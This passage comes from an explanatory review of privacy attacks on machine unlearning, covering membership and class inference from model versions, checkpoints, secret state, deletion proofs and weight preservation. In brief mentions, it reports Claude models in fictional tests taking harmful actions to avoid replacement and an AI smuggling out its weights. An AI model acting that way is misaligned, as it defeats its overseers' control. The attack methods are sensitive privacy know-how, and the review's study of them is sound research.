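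The attacker needs examples of how deleting a record changes a model's outputs, and can produce them with their own models. They collect data similar to the provider's and train a stand-in for the provider's model, called a shadow model. Then they remove one record, retrain, and query both versions of the shadow model with that record, which gives a pair of outputs for a deleted record. Querying both versions with a record that neither was trained on gives a pair for a record that was not deleted. After many repetitions, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair and applies it to the pair from the provider's model. Chen and colleagues used 20 shadow models and retrained each 100 times, but five shadow models worked about as well.

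The model's two lists of outputs, from before and after deletion, can be presented to the classifier in several ways. For a logistic regression trained on Instagram check-ins in New York (Insta-NY), a single number, the distance between the lists, was enough. For an image network that had overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training data than on new data, placing the sorted lists side by side worked better than subtracting one from the other.

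The table compares this attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model alone. In every case, the provider deletes one record and fully retrains the model. Each score is again the chance that an attack ranks a deleted record above an unused one, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Data and model | Gap between training and test accuracy | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
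| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 points | 49.0% | 98.3% |
| Traffic accidents, decision tree | 2.1 points | 50.1% | 92.9% |
| Census incomes, decision tree | 1.9 points | 49.7% | 88.2% |
| Census incomes, neural network | 0.4 points | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.3 points | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| Insta-NY, neural network | 25.5 points | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.3 points | 54.8% | 71.9% |
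| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 points | 63.0% | 88.1% |

Ordinary membership inference relies on overfitting, and the first three models overfit too little for it to work. An attacker who can query both versions of these models can detect almost every deleted record. For logistic regression, the likely reason is that retraining adds no random variation, so any change in the outputs comes from the missing record. The same property made linear regression so easy to attack through its weights. For decision trees, Chen and colleagues suggest that removing one record can visibly rearrange the branches.

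The paper concludes that its attack is relatively independent of overfitting. This holds across the table as a whole, but not among the neural networks. The attack's scores against them rise with overfitting, from near guessing for the two networks that barely overfit to 88.1% for the one that overfits most. The only exception is a half-point reversal between the lowest two. A neural network that generalises well therefore seems fairly safe from this attack, but simple models are not safe even when they generalise well.

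The attacker doesn't need a close copy of the provider's set-up. Shadow models trained on New York check-ins worked almost as well against a model trained on Los Angeles check-ins (98.2%) as against one trained on New York data (98.6%). Deleting records in batches weakens the attack more than this mismatch in data does. When the provider removed ten of 5,000 records at once, the score against logistic regression fell from 97.2% to 84.2%, because each deleted record's effect was mixed with those of nine others. SISA, which splits the data among several small models and averages their answers, also weakened the attack, since each record influences only one of those models.

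### The class of a deleted record

An attacker who does not have the deleted record can still try to infer its class. Hu and colleagues, who also reconstructed deleted images from a model's weights, describe an attack that does this using only the model's answers. In a face recognition service where every class is a person, the class would reveal who had asked to have their data deleted.

The attacker has to prepare while the original model is still running. They start from random noise and alter it step by step, watching how the model's answers change, until the model assigns the input to one class with more than 99.9% confidence. They make ten of these inputs for each class and save the model's answers. After the deletion, they send the same inputs again. If some bird pictures were deleted from the training data, the model's confidence should fall on the inputs made for the bird class,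 so the attacker guesses that the deleted data came from the class whose inputs lost the most confidence.

Hu and colleagues tested this on photographs in ten classes, using a network fine-tuned on 512 private images, about 50 per class. They deleted images from one class at a time and counted how many of the ten classes the attacker identified correctly, where random guessing would average one.

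| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about five images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

For small deletions followed by retraining, the attack's three correct answers in ten tests overstate its ability, because it predicted the same class in six of them. With five probing inputs per class instead of ten, it predicted that class eight times and was right once. Retraining therefore hides the class of a few deleted images rather well, as it did their content, but approximate unlearning does not, at least when the private dataset is so small that five images make up 1% of it.

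When the deleted images came from several classes, the attacker correctly identified two of the three classes in one test and four of the five in another. Random guessing would identify, on average, about one of the three and two or three of the five. The attacker had to know how many classes the deleted images came from.

### People who asked for nothing

Deleting a record also changes the model's answers about the records that remain. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether this change exposes the remaining records. They deleted one record from the Insta-NY data and tried to tell the retained records from records that were never used in training. Using the model's answers from both before and after the deletion worked better than using one version alone, but the score stayed below 60%.

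*Dual-View Inference Attack*, which claims to be the first work to reveal this risk, reports a much more effective attack, perhaps partly because its deletions are far larger. The attacker is a user who has the provider delete 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 means more than a thousand images, and then tries to find out which other images the model was trained on. Few real users own that much of a training set, but several could pool their requests, and the attack still worked well when only 2.5% was deleted.

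The attack looks at one number, the change in the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

$$\Delta(x,y)=\theta^u(x)_y-\theta^o(x)_y.$$

Let $\theta^o(x)_y$ be the original model's probability for the correct label $y$ of the image $x$, and $\theta^u(x)_y$ the unlearned model's. This probability usually changes very little for retained images, because both models have memorised them. In these experiments, both the original and the retrained networks classified every retained image correctly. For an image that neither model has seen, the probability depends on patterns learned from other images, and it changes more because some of those images have been deleted.

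To turn this into a test, the attacker trains shadow models, deletes data from them and collects the changes for retained and for unseen images. A change always lies between −1 and 1, which does not suit a bell curve, so the attacker first stretches the scale with

$$\phi(\Delta)=\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

and then fits one bell curve to each group. For a new image, the attacker calculates how likely its change is under each curve and divides the first likelihood by the second. A ratio above 1 means "retained".

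Suppose the stretched changes average 0 for retained images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.2 for unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 0.8. An image whose confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.97 has a stretched change of 0.04, which is about eight times as likely for a retained image as for an unseen one. An image whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has a stretched change of −0.85, more than eight standard deviations from the retained average, so the test classifies it as unseen. The test will mistake easy unseen images for retained ones, such as a typical photograph of a ship that both models recognise with near certainty.

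The next table shows how often the test was right on 1,000 images, half retained and half unseen, after retraining. The middle columns show the results when the same likelihood test uses one model's confidence instead of the change in confidence.

| Data and network | Original model only | Unlearned model only | Change between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
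| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The second version therefore adds 8 to 13 percentage points here. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the deletion itself. After the deletion, ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images dropped from 81.3% to 67.1%, far more than removing one training image in twenty would normally cause. Two training runs on identical data would also produce models whose predictions match on images both had memorised and differ on some that neither had seen. Separating the effect of deletion from the randomness of retraining would require another retraining with nothing deleted, which the experiments do not include. If that randomness accounts for much of the gain, any routine retraining exposes the training data in the same way. It probably doesn't account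 for all of it, because the attack also beat its competitors after approximate unlearning, which starts from the original weights, although its accuracy was lower.

### When a second answer helps

*Dual-View Inference Attack* also gives a formula for what the second version adds, which it calls the privacy knowledge gain:

$$\text{Gain}=I(M;s_o,s_u)-I(M;s).$$

$M$ is 1 if the record is in the retain set and 0 if neither model was trained on it. $s_o$ and $s_u$ are the answers of the original and unlearned models, and $s$ is either one alone. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the answers reduce the attacker's uncertainty about $M$. If the record is equally likely to be in or out, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. Answers that determine $M$ then provide one bit of information, and answers unrelated to $M$ provide zero. The gain from a second answer is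 never negative, since an attacker can always ignore it.

According to a theorem, the gain is positive if and only if the change between the two answers is distributed differently for members (retained records) than for non-members (unseen ones). If the theorem were right, a provider could test whether a second version is dangerous by checking whether the change has the same distribution for retained and unseen records.

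The "if" half needs a condition that appears in the proof but not in the theorem, which is that the change must contain something the single answer does not already reveal. For example, if an unlearned model's confidence were always the square of the original's, retained records would stay near 1 while an unseen record might fall from 0.6 to 0.36. The changes would differ, but the attacker could calculate the second answer from the first and would gain nothing by asking for it.

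The "only if" half also fails. Suppose each version gives a verdict of "member" or "non-member" that is right 80% of the time, and the two versions make their mistakes independently. They disagree in 32% of cases, for members and non-members alike, so the change between them carries no information about membership. The theorem therefore implies that the second verdict adds nothing. But when the two verdicts agree, which happens 68% of the time, they are right in 94% of cases (0.64 divided by 0.68), compared with 80% for a single verdict. If half the records are members, one verdict gives 0.28 bits of information about membership and two give 0.46, a gain of 0.18 bits.

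The proof shows that the gain is at least as large as the information the change adds to a single answer. This is only a lower bound, so a positive gain does not imply that the information is positive, but the proof relies on that inference. It also relies on the assumption that a change which is informative alongside an answer is informative by itself. The example disproves this assumption, because agreement between the verdicts shows the attacker how far to trust them without favouring either one.

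The "only if" half would hold under two assumptions that the proof does not state. The first is that the pair of answers contains nothing useful beyond one answer and the size of the change. The second is that the size of the change does not affect how informative that one answer is. There is no reason to expect either assumption to hold for real models. A provider that finds equal shifts for retained and unseen records therefore cannot conclude that the old version is harmless.

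### Deleted, retained or never seen

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026) reaches the same conclusion by experiment. Its attack, like that of Sheng and colleagues in federated learning, sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. The change in confidence on the correct label is not enough by itself, because it can be close to zero for both retained and unseen records. The sum of the confidences before and after deletion does not separate deleted records from unseen ones well. Using both the change and the sum works. In the example with the two verdicts, the useful information is also in the sum, which is the number of votes for "member". The attacker trains a small neural network on the change and the sum, again with examples from shadow models, and does not need to know the real model's architecture or the unlearning method.

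An alternative is to run an ordinary membership attack on each version separately and combine the results. A record counts as deleted if the attacks indicate that the old model trained on it and the new one did not. This can give impossible results, such as a record that only the new model trained on. The table shows the share of records that each approach classified correctly for ResNet-18 after full retraining. Random guessing would classify a third of them correctly.

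| Data | Separate verdicts | Both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 80.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.2% | 59.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 83.3% | 92.5% |

Across five unlearning methods, the joint attack scored between 56.9% and 95.6% on these three datasets. It also worked on a small language model with 70 million weights, trained to classify texts. After retraining, the attack scored 73.7% on film reviews and 64.1% on news posts.

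The attack's success depends heavily on overfitting, as it did for the neural networks in the 2021 study. When both versions of the model overfitted only a little, the attack scored 37.5% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CINIC-10, not far above a third. The language model was an easy target because it overfitted heavily, with 99% accuracy on the film reviews it had trained on and 46% on new ones.

Results from the same work can be used to compare the risk to people whose data stays when an attacker has one version of the model or both. An ordinary membership attack recognised 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data when it queried the original model, and 92.9% when it queried the retrained one. The three-way attack, with access to both, recognised 96.1%. Most of the increase therefore came from the retrained model alone. A model with fewer records to fit can fit the remaining ones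 more closely, which makes them easier to recognise.

Across the 15 combinations of dataset and unlearning method in this comparison, using the original model along with the unlearned one raised the attack's score by 0.1 to 12.5 percentage points over using the unlearned model alone. The paper's introduction gives a gain of up to 22.7% over the best attack on a single model, but that figure comes from a comparison with the original model only. The scores also measure only the share of retained records that an attack finds and ignore unseen records that it wrongly flags, so an attack that labeled every record "retained" would score 100%.

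### What the unlearned model gives away alone

How much the old version helps an attacker identify deleted records depends on the unlearning method. After exact unlearning, an attacker who sees only the new model cannot tell a deleted record from one that was never in the training data. Chen and colleagues therefore needed both versions to reach 98.3% on the check-in data.

Approximate unlearning can leave traces of deleted records in the new model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how visible these traces are to an attacker who queries only the unlearned model. For each record, the attacker uses 90 shadow models to estimate how the model would answer if it had learned and then unlearned the record, and how it would answer if it had never seen it. On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen records, the attack ranked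 deleted records above unused ones 45% to 56% of the time across four unlearning methods, which is close to guessing.

However, the model memorises most random records only weakly. Naderloui and colleagues repeated the test with records that a standard membership attack had marked as strongly memorised, deleted together with others that it could hardly detect. For the memorised records, the scores rose to between 57% and 78%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack caught 23% of them after the unlearning method that leaked most at that rate. They suspect that these methods average their corrections over a batch of records, and so correct too little for the most strongly memorised ones. A person with an unusual record may therefore be exposed even to someone who arrives after the deletion, although the average result suggests little risk.

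Removing an entire class is easier to notice. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* acknowledges that an attacker with sample images of every class could check which class the new model no longer recognises. Its own black-box attack works without samples. For each class, it searches for an input that the model assigns to that class with high confidence, and the class for which the search does worst is probably the missing one. The paper reports a success rate of about 78% when one of ten classes is deleted, and compares it with a guessing rate of 50%. But it counts a success for every class that the attack correctly labels as deleted or kept, so an attacker who always answered "nothing is missing" would score 90%. The version of the attack that uses the model's weights scored higher than that, at 98%.

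Hu and colleagues' attack had to identify which of ten classes had been deleted. When the model was retrained without a full class, the attack was correct for nine of the ten. It could also detect the deletion of part of a class, which may not be apparent from the new model alone because the class is still there.

### Whether attackers really get both versions

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* does not consider comparisons of a model's answers before and after deletion because it assumes the provider will take the old model down at once, but it cites no law or company policy to support this. It also overstates the difficulty of the attack by Chen and colleagues by saying that it needs the original model's weights, when it needs only that model's answers to queries.

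Naderloui and colleagues also consider it more realistic to assume that only the final model is available to an attacker. They argue that approximate unlearning edits the original model directly and does not produce meaningful intermediate versions that an attacker could query. That may be true, but the attacks in this dispute use the original model, which could already be queried before anyone requested a deletion.

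An attacker may also have saved the old model's answers, as Chen and colleagues assume and Hu and colleagues' probing attack requires. *Dual-View Inference Attack* relies on requesters who query both versions to check the deletion. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* cites two commercial platforms, DataRobot and H2O.ai, that support several versions of a model. The old version may therefore still exist after a deletion, but this does not show that customers can query it. Four of the five people who wrote that paper had also worked on the one by Naderloui and colleagues, so the same researchers have used both assumptions.

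The sceptics are right about attackers who become interested only after the deletion. Saved outputs from the old model help only if they cover the right inputs. To test whether a record was in the training data, an attacker must have queried the old model on that record, and to infer a deleted class by Hu and colleagues' method, they must have built the probing inputs in advance. An attacker who starts after the deletion has done neither, so if the provider has really taken the old model down, they can use only attacks that need the new model alone.

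Some users can easily get a model's outputs from both before and after a deletion. A clinic that runs every patient's file through a diagnostic service and keeps the results already has the original model's outputs, and can get the new model's by sending the files again. The requester in *Dual-View Inference Attack* has a further advantage because they decide when to ask for the deletion. They can first query the original model about everyone they are interested in and save the answers, so overwriting the model on the day of the request would not stop them.

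## Copies the provider keeps

A provider that takes an old model offline may still keep it in storage, and has good reasons to do so. The old weights are only one of several stored things that depend on a deleted record.

The old production model is the set of weights that answered queries until the deletion. Engineers keep it so that they can roll back to it if the new version has problems. If a customer asks in June why the model rejected their loan application in March, only the March weights can reproduce the decision. Researchers need old weights to repeat published experiments, and a court may order a company to preserve them as evidence.

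Storage systems make backups on a schedule, in case a disk fails or an attacker destroys the originals. One backup can contain the old weights, the deleted record and the logs of who asked what. Nobody selects these files individually, so they are easy to overlook. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that a company has to keep track of how it uses each person's data long before anyone asks for deletion, because it cannot delete data it cannot find.

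Training can take weeks and machines fail, so developers regularly save the model's weights as intermediate checkpoints and resume from the last one after a crash. In some designs, these checkpoints also reduce the compute needed for later deletions.

Cached computations are results that the provider stores to avoid working them out again, such as sums over the training data. They can reveal more than the weights do. A provider that uses linear regression might store the matrix $C$ from the earlier example, because updating it takes much less work than recomputing it. Deleting a record subtracts exactly $xx^\top$ from this matrix, and since every record ends in a 1, the last column of the difference is the record's list of features. For the four points used earlier,

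$$C_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{new}}=\begin{pmatrix}14&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the last column, (3, 1), shows that the deleted point had $x=3$. An attacker with two sets of weights had to know or estimate $C$ to get this far, while an attacker with two versions of the cache only has to subtract.

### How SISA uses its checkpoints

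SISA, a method by Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the data into shards and each shard into slices, and relies on stored checkpoints. For a shard with 50 slices, the developer starts from random weights, trains on slice 1 and saves checkpoint 1. The developer then continues training from checkpoint 1 on slices 1 and 2 together, saves checkpoint 2, and so on up to checkpoint 50. This last checkpoint is trained on the whole shard, and its output is counted as a vote in the finished system.

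Now someone whose record is in slice 30 asks for deletion. The provider erases the record, loads checkpoint 29, saved before the record was used, and repeats steps 30 to 50 without the record, saving a new checkpoint at each step. The old checkpoints 30 to 50 were all trained on the record, so the provider has to discard these 21 files and any backups of them. It can keep checkpoints 1 to 29 and, in a system with 20 shards, the 950 checkpoints of the other 19 shards. If the record was in slice 1, the provider has to discard all 50 checkpoints of that shard and restart its training from random weights.

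Checkpoints save only a modest amount of work, because the later steps train on the most data and nearly every deletion repeats them. Step 50 trains on all fifty slices. If each step makes the same number of passes over its data, the full run takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of work, and restarting at slice 30 still takes 840, or 66%. For one deletion from a random slice, Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that retraining takes an average of $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3R}$ of the work of the full run, where $R$ is the number of slices. Checkpoints therefore make deletion at most 1.5 times as fast on average, however many slices there are. The saving is smaller when the provider handles several requests together, because it has to restart from the earliest affected slice.

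Most of SISA's speed comes from the shards. With 20 shards, a single deletion requires retraining on a twentieth of the data, and the provider only has to store the weights of the final models. A provider that worries about stored copies could do without slices and lose at most that factor of 1.5 in speed on average.

Storage costs give a provider little reason to delete old checkpoints. Bourtoule and colleagues quote cloud storage prices of $0.023 to $0.058 per gigabyte per month, while the cheapest graphics processors cost $0.25 to $0.90 an hour. At those storage prices, 1,000 checkpoints of ResNet-50, an image network of about 100 megabytes, would cost between two and six dollars a month. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that the extra storage is no drawback, especially since developers save checkpoints anyway. Keeping checkpoints that the provider should have discarded costs just as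 little.

### Secret state and perfect unlearning

If the provider discards the right files, nothing SISA stores still depends on the deleted record. Other methods keep a trace of the record in storage and hide it from the public but not from the provider. *Descent-to-Delete* introduced this distinction and a method that works in both cases.

In this method, the provider trains by gradient descent, which moves the weights step by step towards the minimum of the average error. It then adds random noise to the final weights and publishes them. After a deletion, it takes a few more steps on the remaining data, adds fresh noise and publishes again. These steps can start from either the noisy weights it last published or the noise-free weights, which it has kept secret.

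Write $D_i$ for the data that remain after request $u_i$, $A$ for the training algorithm, $U$ for the unlearning algorithm and $f$ for the publishing step, which adds the noise. Let $\hat\theta_{i-1}$ be the secret weights from the previous round and $\tilde\theta_{i-1}$ the published ones. With ≈ for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, the two conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary:}\quad & f\big(U(D_{i-1},u_i,\hat\theta_{i-1})\big)\;\approx\; f\big(A(D_i)\big),\\ \text{perfect:}\quad & f\big(U(D_{i-1},u_i,\tilde\theta_{i-1})\big)\;\approx\; f\big(A(D_i)\big).\end{aligned}$$

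Ordinary and perfect unlearning differ only in the model that the provider carries over from the previous round. Under ordinary unlearning, the provider can carry over secret weights, because the condition limits only the model it publishes. Under perfect unlearning, it carries over the published model, which already had to meet the condition in that round, so the condition limits everything the provider saves.

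A model with a single weight shows what the secret version can contain. Suppose the best weight is 10 with the record and 9 without it, and each unlearning step halves the distance to 9. Ten steps take the weight from 10 to 9.00098. The provider adds noise and publishes, say, 9.03, where the noise is much larger than the remaining 0.00098. But an employee who can read the stored 9.00098 and compute the exact minimum from the remaining data can find that difference. Ten halvings divided the original distance by 1,024, so the employee multiplies the difference by 1,024 and adds the result to 9, which gives about 10, the old weight. With many weights, a similar calculation would recover the whole original model, as far as rounding allows, even though the provider had overwritten it.

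*Descent-to-Delete* proves that its method can be perfect if the training error is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it forms a single bowl with at least a fixed amount of curvature in every direction. The usual examples are linear and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The perfect version needs moderately more computation and noise than the version with secret state. For a model with 1,000 weights, ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 and steps that each halve the distance to the minimum, the paper's formulas give 15 steps for the thousandth deletion instead of 10, and about twice as much noise. For convex errors without that curvature, the technique gave no useful perfect algorithm, so the paper's methods for them keep secret state. The paper's methods do not cover deep networks, whose errors are not convex.

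*Descent-to-Delete* calls all earlier unlearning methods perfect. Cao and Yang's method worked for models that can be computed from certain sums over the data, Ginart and colleagues' for k-means, which sorts points into clusters, Guo and colleagues' for linear and logistic regression, and SISA for deep networks. However, the paper describes "perfect" in two ways, as keeping no secret state and as keeping a stored state that looks the same as it would after retraining. SISA fits only the second description, and only if the provider discards the affected checkpoints.

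### A leak spread over many releases

Secret state can do harm even if nobody breaks into the provider's storage. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) consider an attacker who sees only what the provider publishes after the deletion. They leave out comparisons with the original model because they think the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request. Their attacker therefore has less access than those in the previous two sections.

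Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the ordinary guarantee, with δ = 0 and requests that do not depend on earlier releases. According to the theorem, for every ε above zero, some algorithm meets the guarantee at every release but still lets an attacker who watches enough later releases identify a deleted record.

A small example shows how this can happen. A clinic publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes every week, with random noise added. One patient, Omar, asks for deletion. The clinic erases his record, but its software keeps a single bit $b$, which is 1 if Omar had diabetes and 0 if he did not. From then on it publishes

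$$\text{remaining patients with diabetes}+b+\text{noise}.$$

The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Shifting this curve by 1 changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A clinic that started over without Omar would publish the same sum without $b$, so every release meets the guarantee.

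An attacker who knows the true number of remaining patients with diabetes subtracts it from each release and averages the results. If the average is above 0.5, the attacker concludes that Omar had diabetes. The table shows how often the attacker is right for ε = 0.1.

| Releases | Typical error of the average | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 87% |
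| 10,000 | 0.14 | 99.98% |

At ε = 1, the attacker needs only 100 releases to reach the accuracy in the last row. Without the stored bit, averaging would remove the noise just as well, but the attacker would learn only the number of remaining patients with diabetes, which they already knew.

Chourasia and Shah use a slightly different construction, in which the trace of a deleted record shrinks over time. At the tenth release it is a tenth of a patient, and at the hundredth a hundredth. Their proof adds up the largest possible leak from each release, and the total grows without limit. But those largest leaks come from the most revealing outcomes, which are not typical. Suppose the clinic used this construction with ε = 1 and Omar's deletion request was the tenth. An attacker who started with a 50% chance of guessing correctly could reach at most about 58%, even after seeing an unlimited number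 of releases. The proof therefore does not establish that the attacker can identify the record. The theorem is still true, because a stored bit can have the same effect at every release, as in the clinic example. Software designed to leak many deleted records could leak a different one at each release, cycling through them.

The clinic example shows that limiting what each release reveals does not limit what all of them reveal together, although no honest developer would write such software. Chourasia and Shah conclude that methods with secret state cannot be trusted, including the one in *Descent-to-Delete*. That seems too harsh for its gradient method. In the one-weight example, each later deletion runs ten more steps, which shrink the old trace by another factor of 1,024, so almost all of the leak is in the first release. The leak does grow if the provider repeatedly publishes the same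 stored weights with fresh noise, because the trace stays the same size while the noise averages out.

### What a stored copy exposes

*Descent-to-Delete* acknowledges that secret state requires extra trust in the training system's security. An employee who can read the old and new weights often also knows things that outside attackers have to guess. They probably know which unlearning method the provider used, and if they have access to the training data, they can calculate the matrix $C$ exactly instead of estimating it. If a separate company hosts the model, its staff may be able to attempt the image reconstructions described earlier.

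A thief who steals the original model doesn't need the unlearned version, because the original reveals as much about the deleted record as it did before the deletion request. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a dangerously capable AI that its developer has had to shut down may be reckless if the danger is severe enough, because outsiders could steal them or the AI could smuggle them out. Leaking personal data has different consequences, but a thief would have to get past the same security.

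Courts and government agencies can compel a company to hand over what it has, but not what it has erased. If a person withdraws a record from a company they no longer trust, the company's stored copy of the original model may therefore still end up with a third party they never dealt with.

A rollback can accidentally undo a deletion. Suppose a provider deletes a record on Monday and publishes the new model, which starts giving faulty answers on Thursday. An engineer or an automatic system restores last week's version. The deleted record now influences the service again, and the person who requested the deletion isn't notified. An attacker who hadn't saved the old model's answers also gets another chance to collect them. To prevent this, the provider has to record which deletions each stored version includes and repeat the missing ones before restoring an old version.

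A deleted record can also influence new models through old ones. *Descent-to-Delete* notes that erasing a record from the database may not protect future models if the provider uses older models as inputs to train them. A developer might start the next training run from the old weights, or train a new model to imitate the old one's answers. An inspector would not find the deleted record in the new training data, but the record could still affect the new model. The formal definition of unlearning does not by itself rule this out. If the training algorithm starts from last year's weights and trains on the current data, then rerunning it without the record counts as full retraining, even if last year's weights were trained on that record.

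### Proving that no copy is left

A person who has requested deletion cannot inspect the provider's storage. Garg and colleagues point out that a general proof of deletion is impossible because a dishonest provider can always make a secret copy. A provider with a copy on a disconnected drive could send the same evidence of deletion as an honest provider.

A provider can prove deletion under some special conditions. A checker who knows how much storage a device has can fill it with random data and then ask for the data back. If the device returns all of it, it must have overwritten everything else. Quantum data allow another kind of proof, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Neither method works for a company that can rent more cloud storage and keeps its models as ordinary files.

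Garg and colleagues define deletion for an honest company that wants to know whether its own procedures work. After the deletion, the company's entire memory and everything it has told others must look the same, or nearly the same, as they would if the person had never sent it any data. This covers more than perfect unlearning, which concerns only what one algorithm saves. A forgotten backup of the old model would violate the definition, and so could an empty space between two files if the size of the space revealed how large the erased file had been.

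Users can run narrower checks by querying the model. Testing whether it still recognises the deleted record is not enough, because a model retrained without that record may recognise it too. For a more reliable check, the user adds a small yellow square to some of their own photographs before training and labels them wrongly, say as "ship". A model trained on these photographs may learn to label any photograph with the square as "ship". After the deletion, the user adds the square to other photographs and checks whether the model still labels them "ship".

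Suppose the square produces the answer "ship" 90% of the time if the photographs are still in the training data, and 10% of the time if they are not. The user sends ten test images and suspects the provider if the model labels at least five of them "ship". The user would wrongly suspect an honest provider less than 0.2% of the time, and miss a failed deletion even less often. But the result applies only to the model that answered. The check would not detect a provider that served this user from the new model and everyone else from the old one, or that kept the old weights in storage.

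Cryptographic proofs of unlearning can show how the provider produced the new model. The provider first publishes a digital fingerprint of its training data, so it cannot change the data later without detection. After the deletion, it proves that a specified computation on that data, minus the deleted record, produced the new weights. It can also run the computation on tamper-resistant hardware that signs the result. Such a proof can expose a provider that only pretends to retrain, but it cannot show that no copy of the old model remains, because copying a file does not change the computation.

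Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the provider releases its code and regulators audit it. They consider this enough to show that the deleted record no longer influences the model, as long as the provider runs the code honestly. Like the cryptographic proof, an audit does not rule out copies elsewhere. It can even give the provider a reason to keep copies, because an auditor needs the old weights or a detailed log of the process to confirm that the provider derived the new weights from the old ones by the stated method.

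### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Some providers keep old models as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, promises to preserve the weights of all models the company has publicly released, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), praised the plan as going beyond anything at other AI laboratories, though this is one commentator's impression and not a survey of their policies.

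Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping its old models. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences about being retired. None of these reasons concerns personal data.

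The commitment does not mention deletion requests, backups or intermediate checkpoints. Taken literally, it would require Anthropic to keep the original weights even if the company released an unlearned version of the same model. A voluntary promise cannot override a legal duty to erase, but the text does not explain what Anthropic would do if the two conflicted.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about the model's character and values published in January 2026, also includes the pledge to keep deployed models' weights, The Decoder reported. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that this model, retired on 5 January, would remain available to paying subscribers, and to others on request. It made no such promise for other models. Neither this update nor *Model deprecations*, the company's current list of retired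 models, mentions deletion requests. In the list, Anthropic also says it hopes to make past models publicly available again.

Successive Claude models differ in much more than a few deleted records, so comparing two of them would not isolate one person's data the way the earlier attacks do. But if an old model memorised someone's record, keeping that model available means that anyone who can query it might still extract the record.

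The retirement schedule also gives users time to save answers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. For example, it announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Platforms run by partners, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates. The notice gives customers time to adapt their software, but if a provider gave the same notice when replacing a model after a deletion request, anyone who wanted to compare the two versions would have two months to collect the old one's answers.

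## Copies that users have downloaded

A provider can remove the old weights and affected checkpoints from its own systems and backups, but it has no access to copies that users have downloaded. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before the deletion can run it offline and without an account for as long as they keep the file.

A downloaded copy of the original model causes two separate harms. The first is continuing leakage: the old copy still reveals what it did before, and no later update reaches it. The second is added leakage, which occurs because the holder may be able to extract more by comparing the old copy with the new release. Suppose the old model completes 30 of 100 deleted letters when given their opening lines, and an attacker who uses both models completes 36. The continuing leakage is then 30 letters and the added leakage is six. Only those six result from the provider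 acting on the deletion request, since the holder could have recovered the other 30 anyway.

### Completing a deleted text

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, measured both harms in language models. The attacker has the weights from before and after the deletion, or at least both models' probabilities for every possible next word, and already knows how each deleted text begins.

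How much the attacker is assumed to know depends on the data. The attacker has the first half of each sentence in news articles and biology papers, and only the question in question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Assuming the attacker has half of each sentence is generous, since someone who has half of every sentence in a private document usually has the other half too. Partial knowledge makes more sense for medical records, where the attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit, and want the diagnosis. In every case, the attack only completes texts that the attacker already suspects were in the data.

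A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues treat the old model's probabilities as a blend of the new model's probabilities and those of an imaginary model $q$ that has specialised in the deleted texts:

$$p_{\text{old}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,q^{\,\lambda}.$$

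The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger the longer the old model trained on the deleted texts. The attacker can calculate $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, so they can solve for $q$. Taking logarithms and writing $w$ for $1/\lambda$ gives

$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}}),$$

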